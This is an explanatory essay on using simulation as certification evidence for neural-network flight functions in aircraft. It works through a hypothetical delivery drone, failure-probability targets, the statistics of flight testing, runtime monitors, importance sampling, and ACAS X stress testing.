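# Simulation as evidence for certifying learned autonomy in aircraft

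## Certification, learned autonomy and flight simulators

Aircraft certification is the process by which a public authority decides whether an aircraft design is safe enough to enter service. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The manufacturer must show that its design meets each requirement, and the authority checks the evidence.

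Certification methods were developed for parts that wear out and software that people write line by line, and learned autonomy is neither. It consists of flight functions (perception, decision or control) whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation, not from hand-written rules. Such a function is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters a training program adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Aviation has little experience of certifying these functions. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), a survey of the field, reported that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

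A hypothetical delivery drone will serve as an example. It weighs 10 kg, measures about 2 m across, has a top speed of 25 m/s and brings parcels to suburban houses. A conventional autopilot flies it along a planned route until it is over the customer's address, where one neural network picks a landing spot from camera images and another flies the descent. The maker states the conditions in which it intends the networks to work, such as suburban gardens and driveways within limits on wind and visibility. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (Mishra and Palanisamy, 2023) uses nearly the same example, a drone that copes with gusts and finds a clear patch of driveway, to illustrate how autonomy differs from an ordinary autopilot.

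### The type certificate

An authority issues a type certificate to confirm that an aircraft design meets the safety requirements that apply to it. According to the textbook *Airworthiness*, an individual aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before it may be operated.

EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes four steps. First, the applicant presents a reasonably mature project and settles the certification basis with EASA, which is the list of rules the design must satisfy. Second, the applicant proposes a means of compliance for each rule, such as a test, analysis, simulation or inspection, and EASA has to accept the proposal. Third, the applicant demonstrates compliance, which takes the longest. Fourth, EASA closes the investigation and issues the certificate. EASA already lists simulation among the ordinary means of compliance, alongside analysis, flight tests and ground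 tests, but how far an applicant can rely on it is an open question.

When existing rules do not cover a design, EASA writes special conditions. EASA's *From idea to the sky* gives the example of the Airbus A321XLR, which has a fuel tank built into the fuselage in a way the rules for large aeroplanes did not fully cover. EASA added conditions on crash safety, fire and the protection of occupants. Certifying the A321XLR took 900 hours of test flying on three aircraft and more than 500 documents. For light drones, a special condition contains all the certification rules. Under EASA's *Special Condition Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), an applicant must define the volume in which the drone will fly and the risks on the ground and in the air there, and the certificate permits operations only in that context.

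### How improbable a failure must be

Authorities require failures to be rarer the worse their consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, gives limits for the average probability of a failure per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁵ for a major failure, which significantly reduces safety margins, and about 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people. For a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft, the limit is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. The guidance also says that no single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its probability.

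Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains the origin of the 10⁻⁹ figure. In the 1970s the world's aircraft had roughly four accidents per million hours. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of those, they caused four accidents per ten million hours. Regulators wanted to improve on that rate and set a target of one per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the last step, which assumes a round number of 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft and divides the target equally among them. Each may therefore occur at most once in 10⁹ hours.

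The FAA treats such numbers as an aid to engineering judgement. Meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence", and for catastrophic failures a calculation alone is generally not enough, because the calculation is itself uncertain. An authority would have little reason to trust a failure rate from a simulator more than a calculated one.

### Drone categories and drone targets

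European law sorts drone operations into three categories, which are listed in *Categories of UAS operations* in the version kept in British law. Operations in the open category, mostly low flights of small drones within the pilot's sight, need no prior authorisation. The specific category covers riskier flights, such as those beyond the pilot's sight, and the operator needs an authorisation. In the certified category the aircraft and the operator both need certification, and the remote pilot may need a licence. The United States is still finishing Part 108, its rule for flights beyond visual line of sight, which remained under federal review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

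The delivery drone belongs in the specific category, where the operator carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets the assessment's target at fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground. The operator looks up a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the population density below. A drone of up to 3 m and 35 m/s over a suburb gets class 6. The ground risk class and the risk of meeting other aircraft together determine a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. Class 6 gives SAIL V, except in the airspace with the highest collision risk, where it gives SAIL VI.

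EASA requires a type certificate at SAIL V and VI, even though the operation is not in the certified category. At SAIL IV, the designer needs only a design verification report, as Unmanned Airspace reported in 2025. One accepted mitigation would move the drone from class 6 to class 5, and so to SAIL IV. A parachute that softens the impact could count as this mitigation, but it needs height to open and the landing networks operate near the ground. The case considered here is a maker that claims no such credit and applies for a type certificate.

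The tolerable probabilities for drones follow from the one-in-a-million target. For SAIL IV, EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2024) allows about one loss of control in 10⁴ flight hours from all causes, and one in 10⁵ from technical causes. If no more than one loss of control in a hundred kills someone, then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, which is the target. A year later EASA issued stricter figures for SAIL V and VI under the same title, *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2025). Beside the FAA's figures for large aeroplanes they look like this, as the highest tolerable probability per flight hour:

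| Severity of failure | Large aeroplane | Drone, SAIL VI | Drone, SAIL V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |

The rows are not fully comparable, because a catastrophe in a large aeroplane means two or more deaths, whereas EASA counts a single expected death as catastrophic for a drone, which has nobody on board. According to EASA, several commenters on the draft objected that the catastrophic thresholds were arbitrary. The final document still has 10⁻⁸ for SAIL VI.

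The safety limit for the delivery drone depends largely on how a bad landing is classified. At SAIL V and VI, EASA expects the loss of the drone to kill someone unless the applicant can show otherwise. It makes an exception for crashes during take-off and landing if the operator can guarantee that no uninvolved people are in the area. The failure then counts as hazardous, and the limit relaxes from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. A fenced depot would qualify, but a driveway next to a pavement probably would not.

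### Why software assurance does not fit a trained network

These probabilities suit parts that break, such as a motor bearing, whose failure rate an engineer can measure. Conventional software does not wear out, but it contains mistakes. For these, EASA requires a level of rigour in development instead of a probability, and the level rises with the severity of what could go wrong. EASA's reason is that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, either because it would take too many tests or because nobody can determine all the system's possible states.

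The accepted standard for software is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. The developer writes high-level requirements, such as "return to base when the battery falls below 20 per cent", and refines them into low-level requirements exact enough to program from. Every requirement must be traceable to code and tests, and all code must be traceable to a requirement. The developer then checks which code the tests never ran. Such code points to a missing test or requirement, or to something that should not be in the program.

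The network that picks the landing spot can have a high-level requirement such as "Choose a spot free of people and obstacles." But no one can refine that into statements about pixel values from which a programmer could write the function, and if someone could, the maker would not have needed to train a network. The training images take the place of the low-level requirements. The program that runs the network is short, mostly multiplication and addition, and DO-178C works well for it. A single test image exercises nearly all of that program, so the maker can easily reach full coverage, but the authority learns almost nothing from it about the network's behaviour. That behaviour depends on perhaps millions of parameters, and no single parameter can be traced to a requirement.

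Luettig and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis and add that the standards make no provision for the uncertainty in such models' outputs. In *Machine Learning Applications in Unmanned Aviation*, Schopferer, Donkels, Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center also find that traceability appears inapplicable. They add that aviation risk analysis relies heavily on failure rates, and that how to assess a failure rate for a learned component is an open question. The landing network falls between the two methods because it is software, yet it misjudges some fraction of the scenes it encounters, much as a bearing fails in some fraction of operating hours.

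EASA's means of compliance for light drones currently exclude AI, and the agency advises applicants to contact it early. Authorities and standards bodies are working on rules for learned functions.

### The parts of a simulator

If the landing network has a failure rate, estimating it requires observing a great many landings, which a simulator can supply. This kind of simulator is a program that needs no cockpit or pilot. It computes how the aircraft would move and feeds the flight software the sensor readings it would get in the air.

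At the core are the equations of motion, which for a rigid aircraft are Newton's and Euler's:

m · dv/dt = F + m · g

J · dω/dt = τ − ω × (J · ω)

Here m is the mass, v the velocity, g the acceleration due to gravity and F the sum of all other forces, such as thrust and drag. J describes how the mass is distributed, ω is the rate of rotation and τ the total torque. The program calculates the accelerations at one instant, advances time by a small step, often about a millisecond, and repeats.

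The equations are old and undisputed, but their inputs are difficult to model. Actuator models turn commands into forces. When the flight software commands a higher rotor speed, the motor takes a moment to respond, and thrust grows roughly with the square of the speed. Sensor models turn the computed state of the aircraft into the imperfect readings that the software receives. They add noise and a slow drift to the true rotation rate for a gyroscope, and render an image of the garden from the drone's position for the camera. The simulator therefore also needs a model of the environment, including terrain, trees, people and light as well as wind.

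Timing is easier to overlook. If the network needs 100 milliseconds to process an image while the drone descends at 3 m/s, the drone is 30 cm lower by the time the output arrives. A simulator that pauses the simulated world until the network has finished removes this delay and any instability it would have caused.

Engineers test the flight software against a simulated aircraft in two main ways. In software-in-the-loop (SIL) testing, the software runs on an ordinary computer, often faster than real time and in many copies at once. Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing connects the real flight computer, or other real parts, to the simulation. The test then includes real processing delays, but the simulation must run in real time.

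Verification checks whether the simulator's code solves the intended equations correctly. For instance, with rotors and air resistance switched off, a simulated drone dropped from 50 m must reach the ground after 3.19 seconds, or the code has a bug. Validation compares the simulator with measurements to check whether the model matches reality well enough for its use. A simulator that calculates this fall time correctly to six decimal places could still fail validation, because real drones meet air resistance. The sim-to-real gap is the remaining difference between the simulator's prediction and what the real aircraft does in the same situation. Its size depends on what is being compared, so a simulator may predict the drone's path to within centimetres but render wet grass poorly.

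### Training, searching for failures, and evidence

How much the gap matters depends on what the maker uses the simulator for. One use is to train the network that flies the descent. The network can practise millions of simulated landings without damaging a real drone, while a training program rewards the soft ones and adjusts the network's parameters. The simulator need not be very accurate for this. It is good enough if the trained controller flies the real drone well, which the maker can check on a test field.

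Simulation can also help find failures. Engineers, or a search program, vary the sun, the wind and the clutter on the lawn until the drone does something bad, such as landing on a paddling pool that the network has misclassified as paving. Engineers can then check each failure with a real camera or a real flight. Checking a false lead wastes only a few hours. Failures that the simulator cannot produce are more worrying, because the search will never find them.

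Evidence for an authority is harder to produce because the claim is now about how rarely something happens, for example that the drone comes down on a person less than once in ten million flight hours. Any error in the simulator affects that estimate. If simulated children stand out from the background more clearly than real ones do, the estimated failure rate will be too low, and more simulated landings will not reveal the error. The authority therefore has to judge the simulator as well as the drone before it grants certification credit, which means accepting the result towards showing compliance. It also has to ask where the network was trained, because a network trained in the same simulator may have adapted to the way that simulator draws shadows, and would then do well in the test for reasons that don't apply in real gardens.

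## Why flight testing alone cannot supply the evidence

An authority would not have to judge a simulator if the maker could fly the real drone often enough. The argument that it cannot rests on four premises: tolerable failure rates are very low, test programmes produce few flight hours, nobody can responsibly fly in some of the conditions that matter most, and each retraining of a network makes it harder to claim that earlier hours still count. All four hold for the delivery drone, but they show that simulation is needed only if nothing else can fill the gap, and the FAA has already certified some light drones largely on flight hours.

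### How many hours a failure rate takes

Suppose a drone fails at an unknown but constant rate of λ per flight hour, and one failure does not make the next more likely. The probability of flying n hours without a failure is then

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

The higher the failure rate λ, the less likely an aircraft is to fly n hours without a failure. Statisticians usually set the threshold for this probability, e^(−λn), at 5 per cent, which gives λn = ln 20, or about 3. After n hours without a failure, the maker can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, but that many hours are not enough to show it.

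A fleet of 100 drones flying eight hours every day collects 292,000 hours a year, which gives these waiting times:

| Rate to show, per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

The delivery drone's catastrophic failure rate must not exceed 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the limit at SAIL V. If n hours of testing produce no such failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, so the maker would need 30 million hours. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the hours needed to 47 million, assuming the maker doesn't change the drone in response.

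Real test programmes fall far short of this. Amazon reports that its MK30 delivery drone, whose perception system uses machine learning, flew 1,070 hours on more than 6,300 test flights. Even if none of those flights had failed, they would have supported only the claim that the drone fails at most once in about 350 hours.

### The same arithmetic for software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue that software can have a failure rate even though it gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, because the inputs arrive more or less at random and so the errors do too. They considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running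 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

One possible way around the problem is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

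Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let them vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in 10¹². Engineers use this kind of multiplication to reach 10⁻⁹ for hardware, because electrically separate computers are unlikely to break at the same moment. Programmers, however, tend to make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Even a century of testing would probably not reveal a weaker dependence that made two versions fail together once in 10⁷ hours. Two landing networks trained on similar photographs could easily fail on the same images.

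This left Butler and Finelli with two options they disliked: accept a failure rate high enough to measure by testing, or give up measuring failure rates by experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), found that combining test results with knowledge of the system's structure and good engineering practice raises the reliability one can justify, but not by enough. A clean test record proves little by itself. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and so treats every value as equally likely, should after n hours without failure give only even odds on another n. Ashmore, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), is more optimistic. He shows that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that this is practical in every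 case.

Butler and Finelli found that testers can compress years of service into a short time if a program receives inputs rarely and each test is quick. They set this case aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. The delivery drone has one network of each kind. The network that picks the landing spot makes roughly one decision per delivery. At three deliveries per flight hour, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows one fatal choice in 30 million, so the maker would need 90 million choices without a fatal one. If each takes a tenth of a second on stored images, a single computer could finish in 15 weeks. However, the maker lacks photographs of 90 million different landing sites, with someone to check where the people were in each, though a simulator could at least draw that many sites.

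Stored images are of little use for testing the network that flies the descent. The network issues many commands a second, and each one changes the drone's position and therefore the next image. Testing it requires a real or simulated aircraft that responds to those commands.

### Dangerous conditions and retrained networks

The rule of three also assumes that the test flights contain the same mix of conditions as the service flights. A thousand hours in calm air provide little evidence about gusts between houses. TrasportoEuropa reports that Amazon voluntarily suspended MK30 deliveries after finding, among other things, that fine dust in Arizona's dry air could in extremely rare cases interfere with the altitude sensors. No accident had occurred, but roughly a thousand hours of testing had not ruled out this problem.

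A maker can stage some dangers. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), written for light drones in the United States, lists failures for the test crew to induce, such as disabling a motor at a critical moment or cutting off satellite navigation during landing. But it requires only three flights for most extremes of temperature, weight or speed, and the maximum wind has to occur only once. Three flights without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the drone would fail on no more than about 63 per cent of such flights.

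Nobody should test a drone by having a toddler run under it as it descends. A dummy on wheels could replace the child, but it is a kind of simulation, and a crew can repeat the test hundreds of times rather than millions.

Retraining makes matters worse because flight hours are, strictly speaking, evidence only about the network that flew them. If the maker discovers after 200,000 hours that the landing network mistakes wet trampolines for paving, it may add pictures of trampolines to the training set and train again. With ordinary code, an engineer could point to the lines that had not changed. Training may alter every parameter, so the new network could behave differently even in gardens that have no trampoline.

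Flights made with the earlier network still count as evidence for the motors, the battery and the autopilot. The maker can also run the new network on the recorded images to find where its output differs. For the descent network, that comparison soon stops being valid, because a different command would have led to images that nobody recorded.

### The FAA's durability and reliability testing

The strongest counterexample to this argument is an FAA scheme that certifies "low-risk" drones through flight tests. AVweb's *FAA Publishes UAS Airworthiness Criteria* reported the scheme's start in 2020, when the FAA proposed criteria for ten models weighing 5 to 89 pounds. The applicant flies its drone across the full range of conditions it wants approved. No flight may end in a crash, a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

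The FAA told commenters in its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's earlier MK27-2 that no percentage of failures was acceptable. After a failure, the FAA may reset the count of hours to zero, depending on how much redesign the failure requires, according to the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Wing's Hummingbird.

The FAA requires much less than usual for software. EASA suggested requiring a structured development process for critical software, and two individuals wanted the FAA to require DO-178C. The FAA declined both suggestions because its tests evaluate the drone as a whole. A neural network could therefore pass without anyone tracing its parameters to requirements, which makes the scheme attractive for learned autonomy.

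The delivery drone would probably be eligible. The scheme covers drones with a kinetic energy of up to 25,000 foot-pounds (about 34 kilojoules) that stay below 400 feet and away from open-air crowds, with at most 20 drones per pilot. The delivery drone has about 3 kilojoules at its top speed.

The FAA agrees on the required number of flight hours with each applicant, and neither the Amazon nor the Wing criteria contain a figure. The agency says only that farm work in the countryside requires fewer test hours than parcel delivery in a city. Verdict reported that Amazon had to complete several hundred hours without incident before a large commercial rollout. By the rule of three, 300 hours without incident show that the drone fails no more than once in 100 hours, which is 100,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures at SAIL V.

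When the Air Line Pilots Association proposed a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ for the Hummingbird's automation, the FAA answered that it had considered the drone's size, speed, altitude and operating limits, and did not need to prescribe a rate. In Butler and Finelli's terms, it chose a level of reliability that tests can reach. This can be reasonable. A drone that crashes once in 100 hours still meets EASA's target of one death per million hours if only one crash in 10,000 kills someone. That ratio is plausible for a light drone over fields, but much less so for one whose network chooses landing spots next to people's front doors, because its mistakes happen near people.

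The FAA seems to have noticed the difficulty with landings. Its draft for the Hummingbird called for tests showing that any landing "always stays well clear of all people and other obstacles". Wing and three industry groups objected that no test could meet that standard, and they were statistically right. The FAA replied that it chose the wording because Wing's system relies on automated onboard decisions instead of a pilot's actions. It dropped the wording from the final rule and left the details to the test plan.

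Retraining would also be awkward, because the ASTM practice requires the drone's configuration to stay the same throughout the test campaign. EASA warned that a campaign with many flight hours would limit later changes. The FAA replied that its ordinary rules for design changes apply and that it was still developing procedures for these drones.

The scheme has also been slow. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a university study for the FAA, followed several applicants for 23 months. The whole process was initially estimated to take 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the critical flight tests, and some had dropped out. FreightWaves' *Amazon drone delivery crashes could cause another setback* reported that none of Amazon's first 3,000 flights, made during development, counted. Amazon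 said the formal campaign had not yet begun.

In September 2022, Matternet announced that its M2 had received the first certificate for a non-military drone (Matternet, 2022). Airobotics' Optimus-1EX received the second a year later, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported. Each certification took four years. The scheme was still in use in 2025, when the FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025) included durability and reliability flights in its noise estimates for Amazon's test site in Oregon. But companies have been able to start deliveries without a certificate. The M2 flew commercially under an exemption while it was being evaluated, according to AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*, and Sacra's *Matternet M2 only FAA certified drone* describes Wing and Zipline as relying on operating approvals and waivers.

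### Proofs, monitors and restrictions

Formal verification, Butler and Finelli's other option, replaces measurement with proof. An engineer states a property mathematically, and a program checks that it holds for every input in a given range. For the descent network, the property might be that the drone touches down at less than 1 m/s from any starting height, speed and tilt within set limits. The proof covers infinitely many cases, which no test campaign could do. But it relies on equations for how the drone responds to commands and gusts, and if these are wrong, the proof may not hold for the real drone. The maker therefore has to validate them against real flights, just as it would a simulator.

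Proof helps less with the landing-spot network, because nobody can define a child in terms of pixels. An engineer can prove that the network's choice stays the same when every pixel of a particular photograph becomes slightly brighter or darker. Testing has to establish whether that choice was right and whether the photograph resembles the gardens the drone will visit, and much of that testing would have to be simulated.

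With runtime assurance, the network stays unproven and a simpler, trusted monitor takes over when the drone nears a safety limit. The MK30 has something of this kind: Chain Store Age describes a separate computer that watches the main flight control algorithm and can hand control to a backup. The arithmetic can be very favourable. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains a method for systems that pair a complex channel with a simple one. In outline,

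P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel has any flaw)

Butler and Finelli objected to multiplying failure rates because two programs may fail on the same input. This formula instead multiplies the network's failure rate by the probability that the simple channel contains a flaw. Whether it contains one does not depend on the input, so the objection does not apply. Suppose 30,000 landings without a failure show that the network fails at most once in 10,000, and the assessor is 99.9 per cent sure that the monitor is flawless. Multiplying 1 in 10,000 by the 0.1 per cent chance of a flaw gives 10⁻⁷ per landing, close to what the delivery drone needs.

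Such confidence is realistic only for a very simple monitor. A few lines of code can check whether the drone is descending too fast or drifting away from the chosen spot, but a monitor that could check whether a child is standing there would probably need a trained network of its own. So runtime assurance suits the descent network much better than the one that picks the spot. The maker also has to show that the backup can recover from any height, tilt and wind in which it might take over, and that false alarms do not cause accidents. There are too many combinations to test in flight, so most of this evidence must also come from a simulator.

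Finally, the maker can restrict where the drone goes. Landing only in fenced depots would relax the limit to 10⁻⁵, which the fleet of 100 could demonstrate in about a year. Simulation would still help to show that a drone with a failed motor comes down inside the fence in any permitted wind. But customers want parcels delivered to their homes. A maker could start with depots and isolated farmhouses and extend the service as the fleet accumulates flight hours, which is probably the best use of real flying. Farmyard landings are still poor evidence for landings in a suburban driveway with parked cars and children, so the maker would need other evidence before the first landing there.

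## How simulation campaigns find failures and estimate their rate

In a simulation campaign, a program runs the software under test through many simulated flights, varying the conditions and recording what goes wrong. When the campaign is designed to find failures, the flights are deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the share of runs that fail is not an estimate of the software's failure rate.

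### From operating conditions to a failure rate

The campaign for the delivery drone starts with its operational design domain. The domain sets limits, such as wind up to 10 m/s, but the failure rate also depends on how often the wind comes near the limit. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, therefore want developers to state the distribution of each operating parameter as well as its range.

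The maker uses these to build a probability distribution over scenarios. A scenario fixes everything the drone does not control, such as the wind, the angle of the sun, the layout of the garden and the movements of the people in it. Weather records can supply the probabilities for wind, but probably nobody has measured how often a child runs onto a lawn under a descending drone. The distribution also has to reflect correlations between conditions. Children play outside more on sunny afternoons, when shadows are also sharpest, so a program that samples the children and the sunlight independently will produce too few scenes with both children and sharp shadows.

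The program then draws a scenario at random, and the simulator runs it in a closed loop, so each command affects the next camera image. When the run ends, an automatic check applies a pass criterion. For example, the drone must touch down at less than 1 m/s and never come within 3 m of a person. If k of N runs fail, the estimated failure rate is k/N.

Statisticians call this the Monte Carlo method. If the true probability of failure per run is p, and p is small, the typical error of the estimate as a fraction of p is

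relative error ≈ 1 / √(N · p)

A campaign of N runs, each with failure probability p, should produce N · p failures on average, and the precision of the estimated failure rate depends on that number. A standard error of 10 per cent of the rate takes 100 failures, which means 10⁸ runs at a rate of 10⁻⁶. To be 95 per cent confident that the estimate is within 10 per cent of the true rate, the maker needs nearly four times as many runs.

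The delivery drone needs even more runs, because its limit at SAIL V works out to one catastrophic landing in 30 million. Measuring a rate that low to within 10 per cent takes 3 billion runs, which would keep 1,000 computers busy for almost three years if each run takes 30 seconds. Showing only that the rate is below the limit takes 90 million runs without a failure, by the rule of three, or about a month on the same computers. The maker would have to repeat the runs after every retraining.

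### Importance sampling

Most of those runs would be uneventful landings in calm air. With importance sampling, the program draws dangerous scenarios more often than they really occur and gives each run a weight that corrects for this:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The campaign draws scenario x with probability q(x), but the scenario's real probability is p(x), so each run is given the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by N, the total number of runs.

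Suppose a strong gust hits the drone just above the ground in one landing in 10,000, and the drone fails in 1 per cent of those landings and in no others. The true rate is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. The maker now puts a strong gust into half of the runs, so each gusty run has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 20,000 runs, about 10,000 are gusty and about 100 of these fail, which gives

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶

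The error is again about 10 per cent, but the campaign took 20,000 runs instead of 100 million.

This works only if the maker knows which conditions cause failures. Suppose the drone also fails in one calm landing in a million, perhaps because of reflections from a greenhouse. The true rate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The 10,000 calm runs will almost certainly contain no such failure, so the maker still estimates the rate at 10⁻⁶, half the true figure, with an apparent error of 10 per cent. If one did occur, its weight would be about 2 and the estimate would jump to 10⁻⁴, 50 times too high.

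### The ACAS X precedent

The fullest precedent in aviation is the testing of systems that prevent mid-air collisions. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor is the ACAS X family, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory helped develop for the FAA. Mid-air collisions are too rare for the two to have been compared by counting real accidents. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jets at about one per 100 million flight hours.

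The laboratory's simulations skip the uneventful hours and start shortly before two aircraft meet. An encounter model supplies their positions, speeds and manoeuvres. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes one built from the data of 130 American radars. When air traffic controllers are involved, the movements of the two aircraft are related, so the team extracted real close encounters, about 1,600 a day. Small aircraft flying without a controller's help meet more or less by chance, so the team generated each aircraft's path separately, using statistics from 74,000 recorded flight hours.

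The model stores these statistics as a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables. One table gives the probability of each turn rate at the next time step, given the current turn rate, the altitude and other conditions. Earlier models had allowed an aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension per encounter, but the radar tracks often showed several. The laboratory could sample from the tables to generate millions of new encounters and simulate them within hours.

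The main measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reported the ratio of its probability with a collision avoidance system to its probability without one. The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for an early ACAS X, so the risk with the new system was a little over half the risk with the old one. Some errors in the encounter model cancel out in a ratio. If the simulated encounters are twice as dangerous as real ones with or without the system, both probabilities double and the ratio stays the same. The maker of the delivery drone can't rely on this cancellation, because EASA's limit is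 an absolute rate.

Even a comparison between two systems depends on the choice of encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) lists results for a later version of ACAS X, which reduced the probability of a near collision compared with TCAS by 17 per cent on a set of 75 million encounters, but by 54 per cent on a set of 100,000. RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018.

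ACAS X is not a precedent for learned autonomy, however, because its standardised logic is an optimised table, not a trained network. A web page from the computing centre MGHPCC, *ACAS X*, does say that the family uses machine learning. Engineers specified how aircraft are likely to move and assigned a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each alert. Dynamic programming then found the action with the lowest expected penalty for every situation. It worked backwards from the moment of collision, using the expected penalties at each time step to calculate those at the step before. In flight, the system looks up the best action once a second.

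ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, chooses turns from a table that holds five scores for each of 120 million situations. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified flight computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the space. With an ordinary training objective, the network chose the same turn as the table in only 72 to 74 per cent of cases, because the two best options often have nearly equal scores. Putting a heavier penalty on errors that could change the ranking raised agreement to between 90 and 94 per cent. In millions of simulated encounters, the compressed system did better than the table on most measures and slightly worse on one operational measure.

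The ACAS Xu networks that researchers most often use as a reference are an array of 45, each covering one region of the possible situations, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026). Werner and colleagues point out that compressing the lookup table into networks loses information, and they describe a hybrid design called Safety Net that is meant to keep the compressed data correct. The ACAS Xu networks are much easier to check than the landing network because engineers can compare their outputs with the seven-input table they replace at all 120 million points, while nobody has a table of correct landing spots for every possible camera image.

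### Searching for the likeliest failure

The developers of ACAS X also wanted to know how the remaining near collisions come about. Random sampling rarely produces one, and a search for any failure at all tends to find absurd ones, such as a pilot who dives at another aircraft at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. It maximises

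p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · … · p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in a failure

where x_t is the random disturbance at step t, such as a pilot's turn or a gust, and s_t is the situation at that moment.

Lee and colleagues treat the search for failures as a sequential decision problem. At every step of the simulation, a learning program chooses a disturbance to try to make the collision avoidance system fail. Its reward for each step is log p(x_t | s_t), the log probability of disturbance x_t given state s_t, so less probable disturbances earn lower rewards. At the end it receives a bonus for a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The penalty guides the search towards closer misses until it finds a failure. The log probabilities of the steps add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the failure with the highest total reward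 is also the most likely.

The FAA had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the team could not read. The search therefore controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying them and then try a different continuation.

The team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near collision in 18. Plain Monte Carlo sampling found none in the same computing time. The team also found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of these, each aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two, and all three then received the same instruction, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it. The 18 per cent is not a failure rate,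 because the starting positions were already likely to lead to a near collision and the search then chose the disturbances. Many of the failures also required pilots to fly in ways they almost never do.

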